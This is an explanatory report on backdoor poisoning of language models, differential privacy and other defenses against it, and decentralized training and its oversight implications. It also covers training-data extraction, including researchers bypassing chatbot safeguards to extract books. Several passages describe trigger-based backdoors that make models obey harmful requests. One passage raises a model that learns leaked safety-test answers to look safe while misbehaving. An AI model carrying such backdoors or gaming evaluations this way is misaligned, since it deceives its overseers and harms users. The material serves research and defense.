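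Such attacks are easier than many researchers had assumed. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes tests on 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions trained the models on data that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained a trigger followed by gibberish, and the attack succeeded if the trained model also produced gibberish after the trigger.

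The poisoning attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't weaken the attack. For the 13-billion-parameter models, the 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training tokens.

Gibberish is harmless, but the team also fine-tuned existing chatbots to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples increased a hundredfold. The team did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive a company's later safety training, though in some of their experiments, more training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

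### How many poisoned records the guarantee covers

None of those models had private training. To see what the guarantee would add, start with a clean dataset and insert poisoned records one at a time. Let p₀ be the chance of ending up with a backdoored model when there is no poison, and pₖ the chance with k poisoned records. The definition applies to each insertion:

p₁ ≤ e^ε · p₀ + δ

p₂ ≤ e^ε · p₁ + δ ≤ e^(2ε) · p₀ + (1 + e^ε) · δ

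After k insertions, the δ terms form a geometric series, which gives

pₖ ≤ e^(kε) · p₀ + δ · (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1).

The limit grows exponentially with the number of poisoned records. With ε = 2 and a baseline chance of 0.1%, one poisoned record can raise the chance to at most 0.7%, two to 5.5% and three to 40%. For four, the formula gives 298%, so it no longer limits the chance.

An attacker would choose a trigger that nobody uses, so the true baseline may be far below 0.1%. But even with a baseline of one in a billion, the bound exceeds 100% at 11 records, so it guarantees nothing. With VaultGemma's δ, this happens at 13 records even if the baseline is zero, because the δ term alone exceeds 100% by then.

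This general rule is too pessimistic, however. It works for any private procedure because it uses only one pair of ε and δ, but Ganesh shows that analyzing the actual training algorithm can give a tighter bound. In one of Ganesh's examples, Google's software reported an infinite ε for groups of nine or more. VaultGemma's ε of 2 describes one sequence's effect on extremely rare outcomes, and the effect on more ordinary ones is much smaller.

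A standard approximation gives an idea of the difference. Over many small noisy steps, the outcomes with and without the poison behave roughly like two bell curves of equal width. Their centers are μ standard deviations apart, with

μ ≈ k · q · √(T · (e^(1/σ²) − 1)),

where T is the number of training steps. VaultGemma had 100,000 steps, and each sequence had about a 1 in 24,500 chance of entering a batch, so μ is about 0.047 for each poisoned sequence. From a baseline of 0.1%, the highest possible chance of a backdoor is then:

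| Poisoned sequences | General rule | Approximation for VaultGemma |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 0.12% |
| 3 | 40% | 0.16% |
| 4 | no limit | 0.19% |
| 50 | no limit | 23% |
| 100 | no limit | 94% |
| 250 | no limit | nearly 100% |

The right-hand column is an estimate, not a certified guarantee, but it suggests that the protection extends to dozens of sequences rather than three. That is still too few, because the poisoned documents used by Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, and 250 of them would fill about 410 of VaultGemma's sequences. A hundred sequences would hold only about 60 documents, and even 100 documents failed against models trained without differential privacy, so the mathematics rules out this attack only where it would have failed anyway.

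### Resistance beyond the proof

A bound gives the worst case, and real attacks may do much less damage. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) proves a similar bound and then presents attacks on two simple kinds of private training. The attacks worked once they could alter enough records, but private training resisted them better than the theory predicted.

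Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025), in *Amulet*, found the same with a modern language model. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2, a model with three billion weights, to judge whether movie reviews were positive. Some of the 67,349 training examples contained the meaningless trigger "cf" and a label chosen by the attacker. The table shows how often the trigger then produced the attacker's label:

| Poisoned examples | No defense | Private, ε = 8 | Private, ε = 1 | Trigger filter |
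|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% | 8.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% | 8.1% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% | 8.3% |

For 67 records and ε = 1, the general rule multiplies the baseline by e⁶⁷, a number with 30 digits, so it guarantees no useful protection. Yet private training almost eliminated the backdoor. Waheed and colleagues suggest that clipping and noise suppress a few dozen poisoned examples because they are outliers, while thousands form a pattern that many records share. The model then learns the backdoor as it learns any widely shared pattern, such as the link between smoking and cancer.

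The protection also reduced accuracy fairly little, by at most 2 percentage points at ε = 8 and 7.6 at ε = 1. But a developer may not need it, as the results for ONION in the last column show. This defense uses a language model to find and delete words that look out of place. It worked about equally well however many examples the attacker had poisoned, and reduced accuracy by roughly two points. Such a filter can easily catch a nonsense word, but would probably have more trouble with a trigger made of ordinary words.

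These results come from one task and one fixed attack, and an attacker who knew about the private training might design better poison. Other evidence is mixed. *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (2023) describes earlier work in which DP-SGD gave some protection against certain kinds of poisoning but did poorly against backdoors. Waheed and colleagues also cite a study in which private models were more vulnerable than ordinary ones, and another that attributed the benefit to clipping alone, with too little noise for a useful privacy guarantee. If clipping provides most of the protection, a developer worried about poisoning could skip the noise and keep more of the model's ability.

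Other methods also offer proven resistance to poisoning. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, describe voting as the most popular. A developer trains many models on different parts of the data and takes the majority answer, so a few poisoned records can corrupt only a few votes. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends certified guarantees to text generation, including the commands that AI agents send to other software.

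Privacy research has still contributed some mathematics that security researchers have used. A clear example is *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026), which uses the accounting methods of differential privacy to prove tighter limits on backdoors, covering changes to both the training data and the later input. So far, researchers have demonstrated the method on handwritten digits and thumbnail-sized photographs.

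## Federated learning and its link to decentralized training

Differential privacy limits what a trained model reveals about any one record, but someone still has to gather the records before training starts. Federated learning avoids this step by having each data holder, such as a hospital, train on its own records. Developers have since adapted the method to train large models on far-apart computers connected over the internet, which could make it harder for governments to see who is building powerful AI.

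### Averaging across three hospitals

In federated averaging, the basic algorithm from Google's 2017 paper, a central server repeats four steps:

1. It sends the current weights to every hospital.
2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own records, usually for many steps.
3. Each hospital returns its new weights and the number of records it used.
4. The server averages the weights, counting each hospital in proportion to its records, and starts the next round from the result.

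Suppose three hospitals have 100, 300 and 600 records, and for one particular weight they return the values 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5. The new value is

(100 × 0.2 + 300 × 0.4 + 600 × 0.5) / 1,000 = 0.44.

A plain average would be 0.37 and would give each patient at the smallest hospital six times the influence of a patient at the largest. The server repeats this calculation for every weight in the model.

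The hospitals train for many steps between rounds because sending a whole model over the internet is slow. But the copies drift apart during those steps, especially if the hospitals treat different kinds of patients, and an average of several good models can be worse than any of them.

### What the updates give away

The weights a hospital returns can reveal its patients' medical records. A very simple model might multiply each number in a patient's record by a weight, add up the products and add a constant. If the hospital takes one training step on one patient, the weight for age changes in proportion to the model's error times the patient's age, while the constant changes in proportion to the error alone. Anyone who sees both changes can divide the first by the second to get the patient's age, and can recover the rest of the record in the same way.

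This division no longer works when an update combines many patients' records and many steps. An attacker can instead guess some records, calculate the update they would have produced, and adjust the guess until the calculated update matches the real one. This gets harder as more records and steps go into the update.

A common defense is secure aggregation, which lets the server learn the sum of the updates but none of the individual ones. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. In the example, the hospitals' weighted values are 20, 120 and 300. If the first and second hospitals share the number 57, the first and third share 310, and the second and third share 88, they send:

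- first hospital: 20 + 57 + 310 = 387
- second hospital: 120 − 57 + 88 = 151
- third hospital: 300 − 310 − 88 = −98

The random numbers cancel, so the total is 440, and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.44 as before. Real protocols use arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, which makes each masked value look completely random. They must also remove leftover masks when a hospital drops out partway through a round.

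The total can still leak information, as with the two colleagues' average salary. If the second and third hospitals conspire, they can subtract their own values from 440 and recover the first hospital's 20. Careful users therefore add differential privacy. Secure aggregation also makes poisoning harder to catch, because a server that can't see individual updates can't easily tell that one participant is sending bad ones.

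### The same model at the end

Federated learning changes where the data sits but is meant to produce the same model. When each hospital takes just one step, using all its records, the match is exact. Let θ be the starting weights, η the step size, gₖ the average gradient over hospital k's records, and nₖ/n that hospital's share of all the records. Then the server computes

Σ (nₖ/n)(θ − η·gₖ) = θ − η · Σ (nₖ/n)·gₖ.

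The last sum is the average gradient over all 1,000 records, so the server gets the same weights it would have gotten by pooling the data. With more steps between rounds, the weights match only approximately, but developers still aim for a match.

A federated model can therefore learn to troubleshoot virology experiments or break out of a test environment about as well as a model trained in one place. Its aims don't depend on where the data is stored either. Federated learning comes closest to a direct safety benefit by making some cyberattacks less damaging, since a thief would have to break into three hospitals to steal all the records.

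### DiLoCo

Training a large model usually requires very fast connections between chips. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the chips update each other several times a second, and developers have traditionally kept them in one massive data center. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that with the ordinary method, just exchanging the updates for a model with 671 billion weights would take about 5,000 years over home internet with a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second.

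DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", is a method that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023 to reduce this traffic. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) traces its ideas to federated learning. Clusters of chips take the place of the hospitals, and each cluster gets its own share of the training text. DiLoCo alternates between two kinds of step:

- **Inner steps.** Each cluster trains its own copy of the model for H steps without contacting the others.
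- **Outer step.** The clusters share how far their weights have moved. The software averages these changes and uses the average to update the shared model.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) writes the outer step for M clusters as

Δ = (1/M) · Σ (θ_old − θₘ), θ_new = OuterOpt(θ_old, Δ),

where θₘ is cluster m's weights after its inner steps and OuterOpt is the rule for applying the average change. If the rule is simply to subtract Δ, the result is an ordinary average of the weights. The hospital example shows why. Suppose the weight began the round at 0.3. The three differences are 0.1, −0.1 and −0.2, and their average, weighted by records, is −0.14. Subtracting that from 0.3 gives 0.44 again. DiLoCo instead uses a rule with momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds, and its inventors found that this produced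 much better models than plain averaging.

Because the clusters communicate only once every H steps, total traffic falls by a factor of H. At H = 500, the 5,000 years would shrink to about ten. Epoch AI reports that DiLoCo's inventors saw only a small loss of quality at that setting, but the loss can be larger. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports results for a model with 1.5 billion weights trained on 10 billion tokens. The model's perplexity, a score for predicting text where lower is better, was 18.7 at H = 100, 22.7 at H = 500 and 28.2 at H = 1,000.

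Developers can also compress what they send. For a model called Covenant-72B, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, sent only the 64 largest changes out of every 4,096 and saved the rest for later rounds. Each change took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, compared with 32 bits for an uncompressed number, so the updates shrank by a factor of

(4,096 × 32) / (64 × 14) ≈ 146.

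The participants also synchronized only every 30 steps, which brought the total saving to about 4,400.

### The largest runs so far

Several startups have used such methods to train models over the public internet. The table lists the estimated computation for each run, using the usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

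| Model | Developer | Year | Weights | Tokens | Operations | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 32.7 |
| Consilience | Nous Research | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | Covenant AI | 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1 |
| Orion-100B | Macrocosmos | 2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | not given |

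The number of weights is a poor guide to how good these models are. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* called the Consilience run the largest of its kind at the time, but the model scored no better than guessing on MMLU.

Covenant-72B is the most impressive of the four. At least 70 participants contributed to it, with up to 20 in any one round, and each was expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. Anyone with the hardware could join without approval and earn rewards through a blockchain. In each round the participants computed for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, so they lost little time to their slow connections. The model scored slightly higher on MMLU than Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. Clark (2026) describes it in the AI newsletter *ImportAI 449* as a standard model that people would have been pleased with in 2023 or 2024.

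Orion-100B has more weights than Covenant-72B, and TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos' Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* calls it the largest decentralized run ever announced. But Macrocosmos stopped the run after about two days because of the cost, when it had used roughly 1/700 of the computing power Covenant AI used. At Orion's speed of 9,000 tokens a second, processing Covenant-72B's training text would take almost four years.

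Orion showed that a participant can contribute with a single older chip. Macrocosmos split the model's layers among 48 chips in five data centers, so no chip had to hold the whole model. Splitting the model lowers the barrier to joining far more than DiLoCo does, and it comes from a different line of research than federated learning. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* lists mixed hardware, interruptible computers and open participation as things the company still intends to demonstrate.

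All of these training runs are much smaller than those of leading AI companies. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest decentralized models had used about 1,000 times less computing power than xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B, which came out three months later, did not narrow that gap much. Its training used about 200 times less computing power than California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

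### How far it could grow

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used in the largest decentralized training runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier models. If both trends held, decentralized training would catch up in about five and a half years. A decentralized run would pass California's threshold much sooner, around the start of 2028. It isn't obvious whom the state would hold responsible for a model that dozens of strangers trained together.

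Epoch AI doubts that the trend can last long enough to close the gap. Its analysis found that the methods could probably work at frontier scale, but that decentralized projects would struggle to gather enough chips. It used two earlier networks as guides:

- Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulated proteins, had enough computing power at its peak to do about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. That is similar to what developers used for GPT-4, and a fifth of California's threshold.
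- Bitcoin's network contains about $30 billion of equipment. The same money spent on AI could support a run of about 3 × 10²⁷ operations, which is well above the threshold.

These comparisons suggest that the fast growth could continue for three to six years, but Epoch AI thinks decentralized training is unlikely to catch up this decade. The Bitcoin comparison seems optimistic about copycat AI projects, since Bitcoin miners earn a predictable reward, whereas nobody knows whether a trained model will be worth anything.

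Recent progress has been slower than the trend. Covenant-72B used less than twice as much computing power as Consilience. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes how the network planned a much larger model after Covenant's team left, but the network does not seem to have completed a run of that size.

Model quality also falls as the number of sites grows. Going from one site to eight lowers performance as much as cutting computing power by a factor of 1.5. Extrapolating from this, Epoch AI estimates that training across 10,000 sites would take about six times as much computing power as training an equally good model in a single data center. A company that can afford a data center therefore has little reason to train this way.

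### Finding scattered chips

Many proposals for regulating AI rely on large data centers being easy to find. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) explains that these sites are a convenient place to apply rules because they are visible and belong to a few companies. If developers could get the same results from many small sites, inspectors might not know where to look.

Companies already train models across multiple sites, but this is a smaller problem. NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers about 1,000 kilometers apart at over 96% of the speed of a single site. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a training run across a dozen sites that would together draw 10 gigawatts. Sites that large would be hard to hide, and their owners are not trying to hide them.

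The harder case is a government that secretly breaks an agreement to limit AI training. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect such a government to spread its training widely, perhaps over sites with about 5,000 chips each. Twenty of these sites would hold 100,000 chips, about a third as many as the largest data centers had in late 2025. If Epoch AI's figure for eight sites extends smoothly to twenty, training across them would take about 1.8 times as much computing power as training at one site. That would deter a business, but a government that badly wanted the model might well accept it.

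For this reason, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips more than searching for secret buildings. Advanced chips come from a narrow supply chain, so inspectors could count them when they leave the factory and check later that they are still where their owners say. Twenty hidden sites would need 100,000 chips in total. That is under 1% of the world's stock, which Epoch AI put at the equivalent of 15.7 million Nvidia H100s, so even a small gap in tracking could be enough to supply them. Chips bought before tracking began would be a particular problem.

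Another proposal is to limit how fast data can move in and out of a group of chips. A chatbot mostly sends and receives text, which takes up very little space, whereas training requires large updates. DiLoCo and compression narrow this difference. The settings reported by Lidin and colleagues imply that each Covenant participant had to upload about 2 gigabytes every 21 minutes, or 1.6 megabytes a second on average. Ten thousand tokens of text a second would take only about 0.04 megabytes. A limit could still separate the two, but the gap is now about 40-fold, compared with well over 100,000-fold without DiLoCo and compression.

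Limits like this would work less well against reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. Most of the computation goes into generating the answers, and the computers that do it can send back plain text. Epoch AI describes how Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines in this way to improve an existing model with 32 billion weights. This method does not derive from federated averaging, and an agreement limited to the first stage of training would not cover it.

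Investigators can also find hidden training through people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats hidden data centers and scattered collections of chips as a separate problem from checking the computing that a country declares. Whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary spying could all help find hidden computing without new technology. It is uncertain how well these methods would work, because that depends on how loyal the staff are and how well they lie. Scattering the chips may help investigators, because twenty sites need more technicians, landlords and power contracts than one.

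Today's public decentralized training runs are easy to find. Covenant AI coordinated its run on a public blockchain, and participants stored their updates where all the others could download them. Open projects raise concern because no single company controls them and anyone can copy the resulting model. Epoch AI expects decentralized projects to limit what regulators can control, at least where enforcement depends on large data centers. For now, that matters little for catastrophic risk because the models are far behind the leading ones. It would matter more if a model at their level could give real help with a biological weapon, since nobody could withdraw it.

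### Who paid for the method

Companies developed most of this technology. Google produced both federated averaging and DiLoCo, and its researchers are still improving DiLoCo for reasons unrelated to privacy. The newest version lets each cluster continue when another breaks down. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips, a single large system spent 40% of its time on useful work, compared with 86% for 16 independent clusters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Google's method trained a model with 12 billion weights across four U.S. regions and matched the quality of training in one place.

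Startups carried out the record-setting training runs over the internet. Two of the Covenant-72B researchers work at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal that receives public money, so governments may have paid for a little of the work. But that money would have been for AI research in general, not for privacy in particular.

The privacy grants mostly pay for protections that Covenant AI did not use. Its participants trained mostly on public web text, and its software had to examine individual updates to catch cheating. Secure aggregation would have prevented the software from seeing those updates.

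The Department of Energy's project on federated learning for science is a possible exception, because better ways to train foundation models across many sites could also help people who want to train them in secret. The added risk is probably small, since Google and the startups are working on the same problem and have much stronger commercial reasons to solve it.

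## Memorization and training-data extraction

Federated learning keeps records out of a central store, but the finished model may still contain some of them. Since 2020, researchers have recovered phone numbers, home addresses and entire novels from language models. Hardly any of that text is dangerous, but similar methods could show whether a model can reproduce a hazardous protocol, whether it was trained on the questions in a safety test, and whether its developer used undisclosed data.

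### What can happen to one letter

Suppose a cancer clinic trains a model on its discharge letters, including Anna Lind's. Researchers distinguish three things:

- Memorization means that the weights store this particular letter, as opposed to the general pattern of such letters.
- Extraction means that someone gets the model to output the letter.
- Membership inference means that someone who already has a copy of the letter works out that it was in the training data. This reveals no new text, but it does reveal that she was a patient at a cancer clinic.

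A language model gives every possible next token a probability, so researchers can measure all three. In the standard test, which Google used on VaultGemma, the model receives 50 tokens of a training document and has to produce the next 50, or about 37 words. If the model gives each correct token a 90% chance, its chance of producing all 50 is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so someone who types the first half will get the second half about once in 200 tries.

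If each correct token has a 30% chance instead, the passage has a chance of 0.3⁵⁰, or about 7 × 10⁻²⁷, which is too small for it ever to turn up in samples. If the model gives each token only a 20% chance in similar letters that were not in its training data, their chance is about 10⁻³⁵, so Anna's letter is about 600 million times more likely than they are. The model has memorized her letter even though no one can extract it by repeated sampling.

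At 20.4% per token, her letter would be less than three times as likely as the others. Letters naturally differ in likelihood by far more than that, so even a membership test would be unreliable.

The comparison with unused text comes from Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*. It matters because a fluent model can often guess a short phrase without having memorized it. They tested OLMo 2, an open model with public training data, on Wikipedia. The model completed 7.5% of ten-token passages from its training data word for word, but the false-positive rate, which they set using articles written after training, was 1.8%, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction was guessing. With 50-token passages, the extraction rate was 0.74% and the false-positive rate was 0.04%. They reserve the term "extractable memorization" for text that passes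 such a comparison and that someone could obtain in a realistic number of attempts.

### GPT-2 and ChatGPT

Carlini and colleagues gave the first large demonstration with an attack on GPT-2. They generated a large amount of text, picked out 1,800 samples they suspected were memorized, and confirmed with OpenAI that over 600 were verbatim training data. One sample contained a person's name, address, email, phone number and fax number. Some of the extracted strings appeared in only one training document.

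GPT-2 had thoroughly memorized a few passages of its training text, even though on average it predicted that text only about 10% better than new text. Because the average difference was so small, many researchers had assumed that memorization wouldn't happen.

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) describes a much larger effort, which recovered 165,628 different 50-token passages from GPT-2 and gigabytes of text from open models overall. One kind of prompt also made ChatGPT emit training data 150 times as often as it normally did. ChatGPT had at first seemed safer because its training as a chatbot made it less likely to continue a document, but the prompt bypassed that effect.

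### Whole books

Later researchers measured how much of a particular work a model had stored. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. They moved through each book ten characters at a time and calculated the probability of the next 50 tokens at every step. The table shows how much of two novels lay in passages that a model would complete at least once in 100 tries:

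| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |

All three models had trained on both books. Most models memorized very little of most books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of random passages from the collection, but nearly all of *Harry Potter* and *1984*. Given the first few words of *Harry Potter*, it could produce an almost perfect copy of the book. In books published after the model was trained, the only memorized text the method found was copyright notices and popular quotations.

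Those were raw models that anyone can download. Commercial chatbots have safeguards against reciting copyrighted text, and Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of them in August and September 2025. They supplied only a short opening passage and then repeatedly asked for more. Their measure counted only passages of at least 100 words that closely matched the book. For *Harry Potter*, the best runs gave:

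| Model | Share of book recovered | Longest passage (words) | Cost of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

Ahmed and colleagues had to bypass the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1, but not those of Gemini and Grok. The settings differed between models, so the table isn't a fair ranking. The book it shows was also unusually easy to extract. Across the eleven copyrighted books they tried, most runs recovered 10% or less. They recovered nothing from a novel published in July 2025, after all four models had finished training.

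*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reported a more dramatic but less reliable result, that fine-tuned commercial models reproduced up to 85–90% of books that were not in the fine-tuning data. Some reproduced passages ran to more than 460 words, which is strong evidence of memorization. But the percentage counts matches as short as five words, which Cooper (2026) objects to in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*. It also pools 100 attempts at each excerpt, and the prompts included detailed summaries that could supply some of the matching words. After fine-tuning on synthetic stories, GPT-4o still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*, which the original paper treated as near zero. Without a test on books published after the models were trained, nobody can tell how much of the 85–90% comes from memorization.

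Even text that a model has memorized may be impractical to extract. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but someone making 100,000 attempts per passage could expect to extract only 12.3% word for word. Extracting the most weakly memorized text would take several times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second.

### Tests for membership

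Membership inference should be easier than extraction because the tester already has the text. But some documents are more predictable than others, even to a model that hasn't trained on them. Strong tests therefore use reference models to measure how predictable a document is to a similar model trained without it.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models with up to a billion weights to test whether a given document was in a model's training data. They scored the tests by AUC, the chance that a test ranks a random training document above a random unused one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Under ordinary training conditions, the tests never reached 0.7. For one small model, training twice on half the data raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.74. Hayes and colleagues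 found no correlation between how easily they could detect a document and how easily they could extract it.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) ran the cleanest experiment so far, in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated a late stage of training for a version of OLMo 2 with a billion weights, with the same data in the same order, but inserted some new documents. They paired candidate documents by source, length and difficulty, and flipped a coin to decide which one in each pair to insert. The original model then gave them an almost perfect reference.

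A single insertion of a document raised the probability of each of its tokens by about 2% compared with its partner, the same size of effect as in the 20.4% letter. The effect was in the expected direction in 85% of pairs, and the AUC was 0.767. But when Banaei and colleagues allowed false alarms on 1% of unused documents, the test detected only 3.8% of the inserted ones. A refined version detected 8.8%.

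Suppose an investigator checks 100,000 documents, of which 200 were in the training data. At the 3.8% rate, the test finds about eight of the 200 and wrongly flags 998 others, so a flag on a single document is useless as grounds for accusing anyone.

Training on a collection of documents is much easier to detect than training on a single document. With 13 matched pairs, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the inserted set. The number of pairs needed depends on the reference model. A copy trained on the same data in a different order worked nearly as well, but an earlier public version of the model needed 87 pairs. Without a reference model, tests on single documents stayed within 0.07 of chance.

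### How much text the weights can hold

A model can memorize only a limited amount of data. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated this limit in *How much do language models memorize?* by training small models on random sequences of tokens. Random data has no patterns to learn, so a model can predict it better than chance only by storing it. Each token came from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried 11 bits of information. The researchers increased the dataset size until the amount stored stopped rising. One model with 6.86 million parameters (in effect, weights) stored about 25.1 million bits, or 3.65 bits per parameter. The estimate across models was about 3.6 bits per parameter.

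For a model with 8 billion parameters, this gives

8 × 10⁹ × 3.6 = 28.8 × 10⁹ bits = 3.6 gigabytes.

One such model trained on 15 trillion tokens, so it could store about one bit for every 500 tokens. Morris and colleagues put the size of that dataset at about 7 terabytes, which would make the model's 3.6-gigabyte capacity 0.05% of it. At four bytes per token, which is more typical of English, the dataset would be closer to 60 terabytes and the share about 0.006%.

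Other estimates are lower than 3.6 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 for factual knowledge, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 in a similar experiment with random labels. At those rates, the same model would hold 2 gigabytes or 0.8 gigabytes. On any of these estimates, a model cannot keep a copy of most of what it trains on.

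### Stored text and dangerous ability

This suggests that dangerous ability comes mostly from generalization, which means learning patterns that apply beyond any one document. Morris and colleagues found that when small models were trained on more real text than they had capacity to memorize, they retained less about individual samples and became better at predicting new ones. A model that can help with a failed virology experiment is probably combining knowledge from many sources, not reciting a page about that exact failure.

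The inference is weaker than it looks, though, partly because 3.6 gigabytes can hold a lot of text. A good language model can encode English exactly in very roughly 3 bits per token, so *Harry Potter*, at about 100,000 tokens, needs some 300,000 bits. The weights would have room for nearly 100,000 such novels if they held nothing else. A ten-page protocol would take up almost no space, and the average doesn't show whether a model has stored it.

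"Generalization" also has a broad meaning here, because Morris and colleagues subtract any information that a reference model trained on more data already contains. If thousands of textbooks explain how to grow a bacterium, the method counts that knowledge as generalization, even if the model stores it much as an encyclopedia would. The capacity estimate therefore can't separate reasoning from the recall of common facts. It also comes from models with at most 20 million parameters, so applying it to a model with 8 billion means extrapolating 400-fold.

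Rare documents probably contribute little to a model's dangerous abilities, which probably come mostly from widely shared knowledge and the skill to apply it. If so, removing particular texts from the model would leave most of the danger in place.

### Reciting a hazardous protocol

A model might still help a terrorist by reproducing one critical document, such as a laboratory protocol or the genetic sequence of a pathogen. The extraction studies tested books and web pages, not material like this, so they provide only indirect evidence of this risk.

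Repetition makes memorization much stronger. When Banaei and colleagues inserted scientific papers several times, the effect grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies. At the same 1% false-alarm rate, the test detected 6% of papers inserted once, 41% of those inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times. This is fairly reassuring because it suggests that a model is most likely to store a protocol that appears all over the internet, where an attacker could find it anyway. California's law excludes harm from information of that kind.

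Extracting a document that has since disappeared from the web would be more worrying, and the GPT-2 results show that models sometimes memorize a string from a single page. An attacker would have to know enough to ask for the document, and would then have to trust the result without an original to check it against. Most recovered books contained small errors, and a similar error in a protocol, such as a wrong quantity, could ruin the experiment.

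Privacy research has produced a way to test, before release, for the risk that a model will reproduce hazardous training documents, and two ways to reduce that risk. Developers can remove duplicates from the training data at little expense, as Carlini and colleagues recommended. They can also use differential privacy, which limits what a model learns from a record that appears only once. But if a developer already knows which documents are hazardous, leaving them out is simpler than either method.

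### Test questions in the training data

Contamination happens when questions or answers from a test end up in a model's training data. A high score may then reflect memory instead of ability. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew SWE-Bench Verified, a major benchmark for fixing real software bugs, after finding that leading models could reproduce the reference solutions almost word for word.

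That benchmark measures programming skill, but the same thing could happen to a safety evaluation. If questions about biological weapons leak, a model may look more dangerous than it is, and the developer may add unnecessary safeguards. Leaked tests of honesty or obedience are worse, because a model could learn the approved answers and look safe while still behaving badly elsewhere.

Membership inference could help detect benchmark leaks, since it is easier to tell whether a model was trained on a collection of questions than on a single one. Evaluators could write questions in matched pairs, publish one from each pair at random and keep the other secret. If a later model assigned noticeably higher probability to the published questions, that would be good evidence of contamination. Evaluators would need access to the model's token probabilities and preferably a similar reference model, which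 a developer could provide more easily than an outsider could build.

Paraphrases are harder to detect than exact copies. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) explains that a lightly reworded text can keep its sensitive content without matching the original. A reworded test question in the training data could also give away the answer, and a membership test could miss it. Evaluators may do better to write new questions and keep them private, which requires no privacy research.

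### Auditing a closed model

Extraction can also reveal what a developer trained on, because a model can't memorize a long, distinctive passage that wasn't in its data. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues used this reasoning to conclude that DeepSeek V1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 had very likely trained on at least parts of some copyrighted books, although their developers had not disclosed it. Ahmed and colleagues drew a similar conclusion about the four commercial models.

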